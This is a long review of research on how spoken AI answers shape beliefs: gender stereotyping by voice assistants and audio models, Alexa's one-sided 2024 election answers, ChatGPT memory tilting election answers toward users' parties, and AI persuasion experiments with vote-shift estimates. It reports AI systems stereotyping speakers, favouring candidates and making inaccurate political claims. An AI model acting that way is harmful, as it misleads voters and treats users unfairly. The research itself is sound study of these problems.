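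Direct evidence from voice assistants therefore supports only one step in the claim that spoken answers reinforce stereotypes, which is that Google Home read prejudiced passages aloud. The idea that hearing such passages changes beliefs about a group is drawn by analogy from research on screens, mostly on pictures. The spoken conversations about feminism did shift opinion on a political question, but participants did not rate women or men as groups.

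### A female voice that takes orders

An assistant could also reinforce a stereotype by sounding like a woman, even if it answers no questions about women. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, made this argument in a 2019 report named after Siri's former reply to a sexist insult, "I'd blush if I could". Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that" by April 2019, according to *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a summary by EQUALS, the coalition that helped produce the report. EQUALS considered the new reply flatter but the assistant just as submissive.

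At the time, around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice, according to earlier research cited in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022). The concern is that people who give orders to a polite female voice every day will come to associate women with serving others. UNESCO believes the assistants' built-in subservience also affects how people speak to female voices (UN News, *Are robots sexist?*).

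Research on the subject has often studied how people's existing stereotypes shape what they think of the assistant, rather than the reverse. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) describes early findings that people apply gender stereotypes to computers. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), the researchers expected people to find masculine voices more competent and feminine ones warmer, but participants in an online shopping task associated competence with the feminine voice. The researchers suspected that this was itself a stereotype, since people may expect women to be good at helping. They suggested that biases towards assistants could also affect how people treat each other, but they did not measure this.

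Such a spillover might occur because people hear assistants with female voices obey commands many times a day, far more often than they search for pictures of an occupation such as wig-making. But a listener who thinks of Siri as a machine may draw no conclusion from it about women. To find out, researchers could randomly give households a female voice, a male voice or one that alternates between the two, and measure the occupants' beliefs about women, not just their ratings of the assistant, before and after several months.

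### Stereotypes in models that hear the speaker

Modern assistants compose their answers, so they can now express a stereotype without taking it from a hostile web page. Some newer models also process the user's voice without first turning it into text, and can respond to who the user seems to be.

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested eight such models with 1,370 recordings of everyday speech. They paired each recording of a man with one of a woman of similar age and accent saying the same words. They asked the models which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", and "logical" or "emotional".

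Several models chose according to stereotype. Gemini Pro 2.5 had the strongest bias, with a log odds ratio of 0.63 for occupations, meaning the odds of it choosing the male-typed job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the researchers gave it the same words as text with a typically male or female name attached, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for the male name. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias. Two of them, Llama-Omni and Voxtral, were also poor at telling men's voices from women's, which Gemini Pro did correctly 99% of the time.

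Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, seem to have found the reverse, that models identify a speaker's gender by the topic and not the voice. They wrote first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics, and had synthetic male and female voices read each one. All five models they tested, including a version of Gemini 2.5, were more likely to call a speaker female when the topic was more feminine. The worst model misidentified the speaker's gender in 90% of cases when voice and topic clashed, and in 2% when they agreed.

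The choice of recordings probably explains the difference. Holtermann and colleagues used speech on general subjects, so the voice was the main clue, while Liu and colleagues picked the passages with the strongest stereotypes. The results suggest that a model may stereotype people by how they sound when the topic is neutral, and by what they talk about when it is not.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether a feminine topic made the model's own voice sound more feminine, and found that it didn't. They point out that this is weak reassurance, because these models speak in a fixed voice that can change little. Bark, a speech model, is a better test because it picks a speaker to suit the text. *Who Gets the Mic?* (2025) found that Bark's voices matched the stereotype for 15% of professions, with male voices for mechanics and female voices for hairdressers, librarians and teachers, but that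 most professions got a mixture of voices.

Audio models also show bias in open-ended replies. *VIBE* (2026) reports that these replies vary with the speaker's gender and accent, by amounts that differ greatly between models. When Holtermann and colleagues asked Gemini Pro for short profiles of a man and a woman who had said the same thing, it tended to call the man "authoritative" and "analytical" and the woman "engaging" and "collaborative".

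These audits are direct evidence about speech models, but they did not test whether the models' answers change listeners' beliefs. The tasks were also artificial, since few people ask an assistant to guess their job from a recording. If the same bias appears in ordinary career advice, it will be harder to catch than Google Home's answer about women. Any journalist could reproduce that answer by asking the same question, whereas a woman given advice based on her voice would have to compare it with a man's to notice the difference.

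## Election answers from assistants and the effect on public opinion

Asking an assistant the same question about two people can reveal a slanted answer. A woman did this with Alexa in a video that a right-wing account posted on X on 3 September 2024, two months before the US presidential election. When she asked why she should vote for Donald Trump, Alexa replied that it could not promote any particular party or candidate. It answered the same question about Kamala Harris by calling her "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and praising her for breaking down gender barriers as the first female vice president.

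### How Alexa came to favour Harris

The video drew millions of views, and other owners who tried the questions got similar replies. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers* describes tests on several devices. Alexa refused three times to give reasons to vote for Trump, but gave reasons to vote for Harris that changed between attempts. One answer mentioned a plan to address racial injustice, and another mentioned a tough approach to crime. On the Echo Show, Alexa's replies made no sense and favoured neither candidate. It answered the Trump question with the date of the 2020 election, and the Harris question by saying it didn't know who would win in Alaska.

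Amazon called the replies an error. The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) draws on internal company documents and traces the error to Info LLM, software that Amazon added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. The name suggests that it is a large language model. Alexa at first made fewer mistakes on political questions with the new software.

Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* gives a second account, from an unnamed person familiar with a briefing that Amazon gave to congressional staff. In this account, Amazon staff had written manual overrides, which are fixed replies to particular questions, to refuse questions about voting for Trump or Joe Biden. They had not added one for Harris after Biden withdrew in July, because very few users were asking about her.

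The two accounts are consistent. Info LLM could apparently write reasons to vote for a candidate, and the overrides blocked those answers for Trump and Biden but not for Harris. If so, the missing override explains the difference, and the incident does not show that the model itself favored Harris. Neither account describes what Alexa would have answered about Trump without the override. Another viral post showed Alexa giving reasons *not* to vote for Trump, which suggests that his override covered only questions about voting for him.

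Amazon added an override for Harris within two hours of the video, according to the same source, and later added overrides for all candidates and other election questions. When Washington Post reporters asked Alexa to choose between Harris and Trump, it sometimes replied, "Well, quite frankly, I don't think bots should influence elections." Alexa's earlier mistakes had not all favoured Democrats. In October 2023, the Post had reported that Alexa repeatedly told users the 2020 election was stolen, Trump's false claim.

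No one measured whether the Harris answers changed any votes. Amazon's request counts suggest that few people heard them before the video appeared. Between 21 July and 2 September, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times, or about five times a day, and for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times.

A single answer from Epstein's simulated Alexa won over about 22 in every 100 listeners. If the real answers were as persuasive, and each of the 225 requests came from a different undecided voter, Harris would have gained about 50 votes nationwide. The actual number was probably smaller, since many people who ask why they should vote for Harris may already intend to. Far more people saw the video, but it showed them the bias along with the praise, so it could as easily have lost Harris votes as won them.

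### Answers that lean towards the person asking

Chatbots answer many election questions that Alexa now refuses, and their answers can depend on who is asking. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton University team's audit of this, which used text rather than voice. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that submitted a set of political questions through their own accounts.

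To isolate the effect of ChatGPT's memory, which draws on a user's past conversations, the team had the extension submit every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, typically whom to vote for given the issue a voter cared about most.

Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers were generated using memory. Any constant political leaning in the models should largely cancel out, because the team compared answers to the same question.

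ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers also had to allow for chance. They measured how far answers with memory differed in slant from answers without it, then subtracted the usual difference between two answers without it. If those differences were 0.6 and 0.5 points, for example, the effect of memory would be 0.1 points. The measured effect was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

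The direction of the change matters more for an election. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The team calls these results preliminary and says the numbers may change.

The average includes some much larger differences. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated it −3. But the judges found only two such recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and concluded that most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

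This kind of slant is hard for users to notice. A voter who hears that a candidate wants to cut drug prices has no way of knowing that a neighbour heard about the same candidate's tax plans. The audit may understate how much answers differ in ordinary use, because political scientists chose the questions. People who write their own questions may slant them, as the students who searched Google about abortion did.

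Other chatbots have given more direct advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in one case Claude advised voting for Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, over Nithya Raman, a member of the city council. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also describes chatbots recommending candidates. A single example cannot show how often this happens, and the rate of two in 576 applies only to ChatGPT and the questions the Princeton team asked.

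*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a study of 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races. The study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features, but not Alexa or Siri. No comparable audit of voice products in the 2026 campaign appears to exist. Accuracy differed substantially between platforms, and between questions in English and in Spanish. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes an earlier test in which Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

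Auditing a smart speaker would take more work than auditing a website. A browser extension can save thousands of written answers, but a researcher studying a speaker has to play each question aloud, record the reply and transcribe it. The transcript would still leave out any stress or hesitation in the voice. Until someone does such an audit, there is no good estimate of how often spoken election answers favour a side, or which side.

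### How far conversations move people, and how long the change lasts

The largest experiments on political persuasion by AI also used text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three of them, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to persuade its user of a position. People rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average.

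Across conditions, the conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points more than having no persuasive conversation did. The effect was larger, at 15.2 points, among people who disagreed at the start. These conversations were meant to persuade, unlike an assistant's answer to an ordinary question, so the figures are probably closer to an upper limit than to an everyday effect.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. With GPT-4o, conversation was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the message, which implies effects of about ten points for the conversation and seven for the message. The message therefore had roughly 70% of the effect of several minutes of discussion. It would take more than a minute to read aloud, which is longer than most spoken answers.

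The amount of information in a conversation seems to explain much of how persuasive it is. Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, but giving the model personal details about the user added only 0.43 points on average. The Princeton result therefore matters more for suggesting that the information voters receive varies with their politics than for suggesting that ChatGPT can tailor its arguments to each voter.

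More claims also meant more errors. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 29.7% of claims would be inaccurate with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, compared with 16.0% on average. But telling one model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive than asking it for facts. The errors may therefore have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

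The best evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from the first of the three experiments. The researchers asked participants about the same issues again a month later. They found that 36% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained for a set of ten issues, and 42% for a much broader set.

Both figures come from written conversations about policies. Attitudes to well-known candidates could return to their starting point sooner, because voters keep hearing about them. For speech, the only comparable follow-up is OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice, which cannot be used to estimate how quickly the effect fades.

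A second large study, published in *Nature* in December 2025, looked at candidates instead of issues. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues recruited voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American part, about 2,300 people rated their support for Trump or Harris, according to Smithsonian magazine. They then chatted with an AI that argued for one of the two.

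In all three countries, people moved towards the candidate they had liked less. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the United States, the pro-Trump AI won some support among Harris voters and the pro-Harris AI won some among Trump voters. The result extends the evidence from foreign politicians and single issues to candidates whom voters already knew well.

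Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in an ordinary campaign. The warning may have made them more resistant. Someone who asks an assistant for neutral information gets no such warning, but also seldom spends several minutes arguing with it.

Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* accompanied the study, warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' information. One side's arguments may therefore contain more errors than the other's, even when the model is told to be truthful.

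### From the laboratory to the electorate

Epstein and colleagues used their own experiments to estimate how many votes biased answers could shift in a US national election. They assumed 150 million voters, 10% of them undecided. They took the size of the effect from their experiment with biased answer boxes on a screen, rather than the one with a simulated Alexa. The boxes increased the favoured candidate's votes by about 39%. If undecided voters were evenly split to begin with, that increase would shift 19.5 of every 100 of them (0.39 × 50).

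The product is 2.9 million votes. Each vote that switches candidates changes the margin by two, so the margin changes by 5.8 million. Using the result for one spoken answer from the simulated Alexa would raise the estimate of 2.9 million votes to about 3.3 million.

This calculation assumes that every undecided voter receives a biased answer and that the effect lasts until polling day. Two more figures allow weaker assumptions. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, Pew found that 8% of US adults had used AI for election information. The experiments on issues suggest that about 40% of an effect remains after a month.

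| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | | 150,000,000 |
| Undecided | 10% | 15,000,000 |
| Move to the favoured candidate after a biased answer | 19.5% | 2,925,000 |
| Ask an AI about the election | 8% | 234,000 |
| Still moved after a month | 40% | 93,600 |

The figure in the last row is about 3% of the original estimate. Divided evenly among the 50 states, it comes to fewer than 1,900 votes in each, which could decide only a very close race. For people who ask on the day before they vote, the effect has little time to fade, so the 234,000 in the row above is the better figure.

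Every number in the table is open to dispute, but exposure is the most uncertain because surveys ask about it in different ways. The Princeton team also cites a survey in which 40% of adults had used AI for election information, which would raise the last row to 468,000. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, which would give about 176,000. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% of adults get news from chatbots, though not necessarily about elections. All these figures cover AI in general, so the share of people who ask about an election aloud must be smaller.

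The table also assumes that undecided voters use AI as often as everyone else. They might use it less if they care little about politics, or more if they want help deciding. And many questions about elections leave little room for favouring a candidate. For example, a voter who asks when the polls close is counted in the 8% but is unlikely to hear an answer that changes their vote.

The 19.5% figure is probably too high for a presidential race, because participants in the answer-box experiment knew almost nothing about the candidates. In another experiment, a single biased search about Clinton and Trump moved undecided Americans much less, with increases of 11.5% and 14.3%. Using those increases in the table instead of 39% reduces the last row to between 28,000 and 34,000 votes.

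The most important assumption is that every biased answer favours the same candidate. If some favour the other one, the shifts partly cancel out:

**Net votes gained = votes moved × (2s − 1)**

Here s is the share of biased answers that favour the candidate who benefits overall. If s is 1, the net gain is all 94,000 votes. If s is 0.6, with the other 40% of biased answers favouring the opponent, the net gain is about 19,000 votes (94,000 × 0.2). If the answers are evenly split, the net gain is zero, although individual voters have still changed their minds.

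The Princeton audit suggests that some of the slant cancels out, because memory moved answers towards each user's own party. Small pushes in opposite directions would have little effect on the national total, but they could make each party's supporters slightly firmer in their views.

A similar calculation works for opinion on an issue. Suppose that 8% of adults had a conversation as persuasive as the average one in the UK experiments, and that every AI argued for the same side. The population's average opinion would move by 0.75 points on the 100-point scale (9.4 × 0.08), and this shift would shrink to 0.3 points after a month. A normal opinion poll could not detect a change that small. The shift is proportional to the share of adults who have such conversations, so it would be five times as large if the share were 40%.

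### Competing messages or steady pressure?

One reason to doubt that AI answers will sway elections is that voters also get information from many other sources. In the Caucus AI survey, 68% said they were likely to learn about the 2026 candidates from news articles, over four times the share who planned to ask a chatbot. Parties also advertise, canvass and answer each other's claims. Laboratory experiments exclude these competing sources and measure participants' opinions before they encounter them again.

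People also have limited time and attention for political conversations with assistants. Hackenburg and colleagues found the largest effects in long conversations full of information, but they doubt that many people would choose to have such conversations outside a paid study. Alexa's request counts support that doubt, at least for smart speakers. In six weeks it received 225 requests about Harris and 14,000 about Trump, which are both small numbers for a product in millions of homes.

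Epstein and colleagues reply that their estimate may be too low, because a voter could hear the same slant for months. They add that as many as 60% of voters may be undecided six months before an election. Using 60% instead of 10% would make the last row of the table six times as large, about 560,000 votes, although the effect of an answer heard in May would have six months to fade instead of one.

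They also expect the effect of biased answers to add to that of biased search results, search suggestions and newsfeeds. This is plausible when all of them favour the same side, but their experiments do not show how these effects combine. A second source might repeat what a voter has already accepted and change little. In the repeated test with the simulated Alexa, most of the gain came in the first round.

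The argument about competition is stronger. Campaign staff can respond to a television advertisement because they can see it, but they never hear what a smart speaker tells someone at home, so they cannot respond to it.

The Alexa incident supports part of this argument. The gap in the overrides lasted about six weeks without public complaint, and Amazon fixed it only after the video. Trump's spokesman asked whether the company would have found the problem on its own. However, once one owner had noticed the difference, millions of people could see it and thousands could repeat the test. A video can convincingly show an assistant refusing a request about one candidate and praising the other, but not the slant that the Princeton team measured, which appears only in the average of many answers.

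Epstein and colleagues also argue that bias can arise without a political plan. They use the phrase "algorithmic neglect" for systems that pick up the prejudices of programmers and users because nobody corrects them. Alexa's missing override fits the general idea, though the neglect was in a list that staff maintained by hand. The evidence is much weaker for Epstein and colleagues' further assumption that nearly all single-answer systems would favor the same candidates. For example, the six models that wrote about issues in the Swedish election did not all take the same positions.

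The Princeton figure of 0.10 standard deviations cannot settle the matter, because it measures only how memory changes an answer. If ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly the same way for every user, they would do so with memory on or off, and the comparison would not detect it. GPT-4o did show such a lean in the spoken conversations about feminism. A shared lean on an issue need not lead to a shared preference for a candidate, but it is a bias that would add up across voters instead of cancelling out.

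## Attempts to make spoken answers balanced

If a one-sided answer changes minds because listeners hear only one side, adding the other side should remove the effect. The simulated Alexa experiment partly tested this in speech. Among controls, who heard two answers for each candidate, votes barely changed overall, although some people may have changed their votes in opposite directions.

Balance seems to matter less on a screen, where people choose what to read. In *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024) asked 255 people to look for arguments about abortion or obesity on a page of ten results. Some pages alternated the two sides, and others put six results for one side at the top. The arrangement had no detectable effect on how much people's attitudes changed. That change was related to how strong their original views were and how much they favoured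 results that agreed with them. A listener can't pick out only the half they agree with, so balance may have more effect in a spoken answer, provided the listener hears all of it.

### The time a second side takes

At 150 words a minute, a 30-word argument takes 12 seconds to say, so four take 48.

| Answer | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence that states both positions | 16 | 6 |
| One argument for one side | 30 | 12 |
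| One argument for each side | 60 | 24 |
| Two arguments for each side | 120 | 48 |
| One argument for each side on four subtopics | 240 | 96 |

The last row shows how long it takes to cover basic income fairly if tax, capitalism, healthcare and poverty each need an argument for and against. Synthetic voices can speak faster than the table assumes. For *Everything We Hear*, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Gadiraju and Spina (2024) prepared two synthetic podcasts of about 155 words each, which last 47 and 50 seconds. At those speeds, the 48-second answer would take 36 to 39 seconds. Ji and colleagues suggest slowing the voice down for controversial opinions so that listeners have time to consider them, but they did not test the idea. At 120 words a minute, the same answer would take a full minute.

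The first row shows that most of the time goes to detail rather than balance. An assistant could say, "Supporters say zoos save species from extinction, while critics say captivity harms animals such as elephants." This sentence is shorter than a single 30-word argument, and a cook who says "stop" after ten seconds has still heard both positions. The listener gets little evidence to weigh but learns that there is another side to ask about.

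Little is known about how long people will listen to an answer on a contested question. Some of Wang's participants stopped a podcast within three minutes, and people at home may have less patience. Companies that run voice assistants could get a better estimate from their records of when users interrupt.

Listeners may also not notice whether an answer is balanced. Few people reported bias in the simulated Alexa once a single answer supported the opponent. Ratings of how fair an answer sounded would therefore be a poor test of whether it was balanced, because a token objection might satisfy people. Balance also doesn't necessarily lead people to reconsider. In Song and colleagues' experiment with typed chat, the chatbot that opposed people's views changed more opinions than the one that gave both sides.

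### Suggesting the next question

An assistant could instead keep its first answer short and prompt the listener to ask for more. This is meant to help at a later step, when a listener accepts an agreeable answer and stops there. Researchers have tried this approach with spoken material.

In *Guiding Oral Conversations*, Gohsen, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) compared six ways for a voice to steer people towards a particular question. They recruited 965 participants through Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one technique and one of three scenarios. In the scenario most like searching on a contested question, people had to learn the arguments for and against universal basic income before a political decision. The other two scenarios were visiting a museum and comparing products.

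Each participant listened to ten short recordings and, during or after each one, typed the first question that came to mind. The researchers had picked three topics in each recording beforehand, and they highlighted one at random. For example, one recording described the architect Walter Gropius, and one of its topics was the Bauhaus School, which he founded. The table shows how often people asked about the highlighted topic in the 8,376 questions the researchers kept.

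| Technique | What the voice did with "Bauhaus School" | Basic income scenario | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suggestion | Asked what else the listener wanted to know about it | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Repetition | Mentioned it again in a new sentence | 32.8% | 22.8% |
| Last position | Put it at the end of the sentence | 27.8% | 21.1% |
| Emphasis | Stressed it | 24.7% | 18.3% |
| Pauses | Paused for half a second before and after it | 22.2% | 17.8% |
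| Reverb | Added an echo | 21.8% | 15.1% |

Explicit suggestion was more than twice as effective as any other technique overall. Gohsen and colleagues concluded that all six techniques had some effect, but the effects of the weakest are doubtful. Their published counts imply that each topic the voice had not highlighted came up in about 15% of people's questions, the same rate as for topics highlighted with an echo.

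The researchers looked for subtler techniques because, according to Gohsen and colleagues, suggesting a question after every answer soon feels restrictive and repetitive. But among the subtler techniques, repetition made people more frustrated and less satisfied with their own performance, and the echo made the speech sound less natural and clear than any other technique did.

An assistant that has just given the case for zoos could use the explicit technique by adding, "Do you want to hear the case against?" This takes about three seconds. The 50% figure does not show that half of listeners would say yes, because the experiment required everyone to ask a question, while a person at home can say nothing. The experiment also highlighted topics rather than opposing stances, and a committed supporter of zoos may be less willing to ask about the case against them than about the Bauhaus. The researchers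 did not measure attitudes, and in Leung and Urminsky's study, a prompted second search did not make people less attached to their first beliefs.

*Timing of Aspect Suggestion to Encourage Diverse Information Acquisition* (2024) reports a smaller experiment in which 27 people searched by voice and heard spoken answers. A person behind the scenes played the part of the system, which is called the Wizard of Oz method. One version of the system never suggested what to ask about next, another made suggestions straight after each answer, and a third waited until the user was struggling to think of a question.

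Suggestions led people to obtain more diverse information. People who got delayed suggestions came up with more questions of their own, but participants said they preferred immediate suggestions when they knew little about the subject or had no ideas. A listener who doesn't realise an answer left something out is in a similar position, so immediate suggestions may suit contested questions better. These results are tentative because there were only 27 participants, and more diverse information need not include an opposing view.

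Amazon researchers found in *Follow-on Question Suggestion via Voice Hints for Voice Assistants* (2023) that reading out a string of suggested questions makes a poor spoken hint. They trained a model to combine the suggestions into one natural sentence, which people strongly preferred.

All these techniques work in whatever direction the designer chooses, so they could also strengthen the confirmation loop.

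### Warning sounds

A sound could alert listeners who would never ask for more information. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues proposed using sounds to flag misinformation in podcasts, much as websites put warning labels on dubious claims. They preferred sounds to spoken warnings because a second voice would interfere with the first.

One planned experiment would warn listeners about false statements with auditory icons, which are sounds that people associate with everyday objects or events. Earlier research suggests that these are easier to learn than abstract tones. For a false statement about altitude sickness, the icon would sound like whispers in the wind. For one about carpenter bees, it would be a buzzing swarm with distorted voices. Alarm bells would be the alternative for both topics. The experiment would play the sound before the false passage, during it, after it, or both before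 and after it, and compare these with no warning.

The 2024 paper describes a design but reports no results. The researchers did not know whether untrained listeners would connect the sounds with misinformation, or whether the sounds would make the podcast harder to follow. Someone who hears buzzing in a programme about bees could easily mistake it for a sound effect. People might also ignore a warning about a claim they already believe.

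Warning sounds suit false statements better than one-sided answers. A producer can place a sound beside false words, but an answer that gives three true arguments for zoos has none to mark, because the problem is what the answer leaves out. An assistant could play a sound before the whole answer, but saying "This is only the case for zoos" would be clearer and take about three seconds. A system that can tell its answer is one-sided could also just add the other side. Warnings would be more useful when an assistant plays somebody else's material, such as a podcast.

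### Labels on results pages

Researchers have properly tested warnings and labels on screens, with mixed results. *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments, the second with 307 people who had strong views on milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Some saw a label warning of confirmation bias on results that agreed with them. For others, the page also hid those results until they clicked a button.

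On an ordinary page, an average of 53% of people's clicks went to results that agreed with them, compared with 41% when the page only had labels and 34% when it also hid the results.

Hiding results seemed to work better than labelling them visibly, but people may have been avoiding the extra click rather than heeding the warning. To find out, the researchers put the same labels on randomly chosen results, where the warning made no sense. People still avoided the hidden results, but they did not avoid the visibly labelled ones in the same way. This difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.005). Of the people who had results hidden from them, 56% never opened any. Neither kind of label had a detectable effect on attitudes. Rieger and colleagues concluded that hiding results risks manipulating people, and recommended visible labels.

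Spoken answers are more like the hidden results than the labelled ones, because a listener has to make at least one more request to hear anything the assistant leaves out. More than half of these participants did not click even once, so it would be risky to correct for a listener's confirmation bias by leaving out arguments they already accept.

Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, tested labels that named the stance of each result: against, neutral or in favour. Their 203 participants had strong opinions on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. On some pages, the top four results all opposed the participant's view, and on others they were neutral. The researchers measured the diversity of people's clicks with the Shannon index:

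**Diversity = −(a ln a + n ln n + f ln f)**

Here a, n and f are the shares of clicks on results that are against, neutral and in favour, and a stance with no clicks adds zero to the index. The index is 0 if every click goes to one stance and about 1.1 if clicks are split evenly among the three.

Labels made clicks more diverse (p < 0.001). On search pages with neutral results at the top, the average diversity score rose from 0.24 without labels to 0.55 with them. But much of the increase seems to have come from people opening fewer neutral results, defined as those that gave equal numbers of arguments for both sides. Someone who opened two neutral results would score 0, while someone who opened one result favoring each side would score 0.69 without necessarily reading a fairer mixture of arguments.

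Wu and colleagues also found no evidence that the labels offset a biased ranking (p = 0.14) or affected how far people's attitudes changed. Participants saw only correctly labelled results. In practice, some labels would be wrong, because the software that assigned them scored 0.72 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

A spoken label such as "one argument against" takes about a second. In the screen experiments, readers used the labels to choose what to open. Listeners can't do that, but they might learn from a label that another side exists. The experiments did not test whether labels help in this way.

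### What developers tell their models

Developers can also instruct a model to give balanced answers. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models behave. The February 2025 version includes the rule "Assume an objective point of view". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists this as a user-level rule, meaning a default that developers and users can override. A company could therefore build a voice product that deliberately takes sides, much as Frantzi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a stance on feminism.

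The Model Spec also forbids steering users by emphasising some perspectives and omitting others, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. For example, a model asked about taxation should give the pros and cons without taking a stance. A written answer can do this by adding a paragraph, but listeners may lose patience if the extra paragraph is read aloud.

When OpenAI announced that version, it mentioned voice conversations only as a matter of style, with the goal of "clarity and usability". Another rule requires a model to use the preset voice. Neither specifies which arguments a model should keep when a full answer is too long to say, or requires it to read both sides with equal confidence. An answer in ChatGPT Voice could also lose its balance when the speaking model shortens what the search model found.

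A rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The Princeton audit found a small slant in ChatGPT's election answers, but it came mostly from selective emphasis, which the rule is meant to prevent.

Amazon and Google responded to their assistants' failures with scripted refusals and more authoritative sources. Neither change by itself gives the listener a second view.

### When equal time misleads

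Giving each side the same number of arguments suits the question "Should zoos exist?" better than "Is cell phone radiation safe?" Suppose nine out of ten good studies of phone radiation found no harm. An answer with two arguments for each side would devote half its length to a tenth of the evidence, and a listener could reasonably conclude that scientists were evenly divided.

Wu and colleagues raise the problem of false balance in their own remedy, using climate change as an example. Giving equal space to people who accept climate change and people who deny it can make the matter seem unsettled, which may be worse than weighing the evidence.

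One view is that balance suits questions of value better than questions of fact. In their study of abortion and obesity, Rieger and colleagues contrast the legalisation of recreational drugs, where both sides have reasonable arguments, with the claim that human activity is the main cause of climate change, where the evidence is on one side. A listener who asks about zoos needs to hear about both an elephant's freedom and the survival of a species, because no measurement can establish how much one is worth compared with the other. If the question is about phone radiation, the listener needs to know what most studies have found and how certain the finding is, and perhaps why some people still doubt it.

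Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether zoo breeding programmes save species is a factual question, while how much remaining uncertainty about radiation a parent should accept for a child depends on values. An assistant can follow the evidence on the factual part and present more than one view on the rest. In Maginative's other example of OpenAI's rule, the assistant should present both economic and environmental arguments about climate policy, which does not require giving equal time to the claim that the climate isn't changing.

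Even with this distinction, someone has to decide which questions the evidence has settled, and a mistake would produce a one-sided answer that its designers believed was correct. The fairness measures used for spoken passages have the same limitation. They can work with a fair share other than one half, but they can't determine what that share should be.

Researchers should probably test answers to factual questions differently from answers to questions of value. After an answer about phone radiation, they could ask listeners what proportion of studies found harm and compare the replies with the real figure. There is no correct rating for zoos, so it would be better to test whether listeners can state the main argument on each side, and whether their average attitude depends on which version of the answer they heard.
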